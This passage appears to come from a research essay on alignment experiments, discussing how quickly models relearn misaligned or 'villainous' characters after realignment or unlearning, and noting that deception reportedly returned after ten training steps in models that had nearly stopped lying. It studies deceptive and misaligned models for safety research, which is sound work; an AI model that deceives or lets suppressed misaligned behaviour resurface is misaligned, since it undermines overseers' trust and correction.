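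Superficial features of the training data can affect the speed of relearning too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then realigned them. Realignment seemed very fast, but most of that speed disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A relearning test would therefore need villainous and ordinary examples of similar length and format. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the longer models have trained on a kind of text, the faster they adapt to it later, even after other training in between. The comparison models should therefore have seen similar amounts of text about the character.

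A character made up for an experiment may also be easier to remove than one learned in pre-training. When Deeb and Roger taught a model made-up birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, far lower than for facts from pre-training. A villain who appears in thousands of novels in the pre-training data might be as hard to remove as those facts. Li's team leave retraining to future work, but the characters that PACE suppresses would probably come back quickly, since deception came back after ten steps in models that had almost stopped lying.
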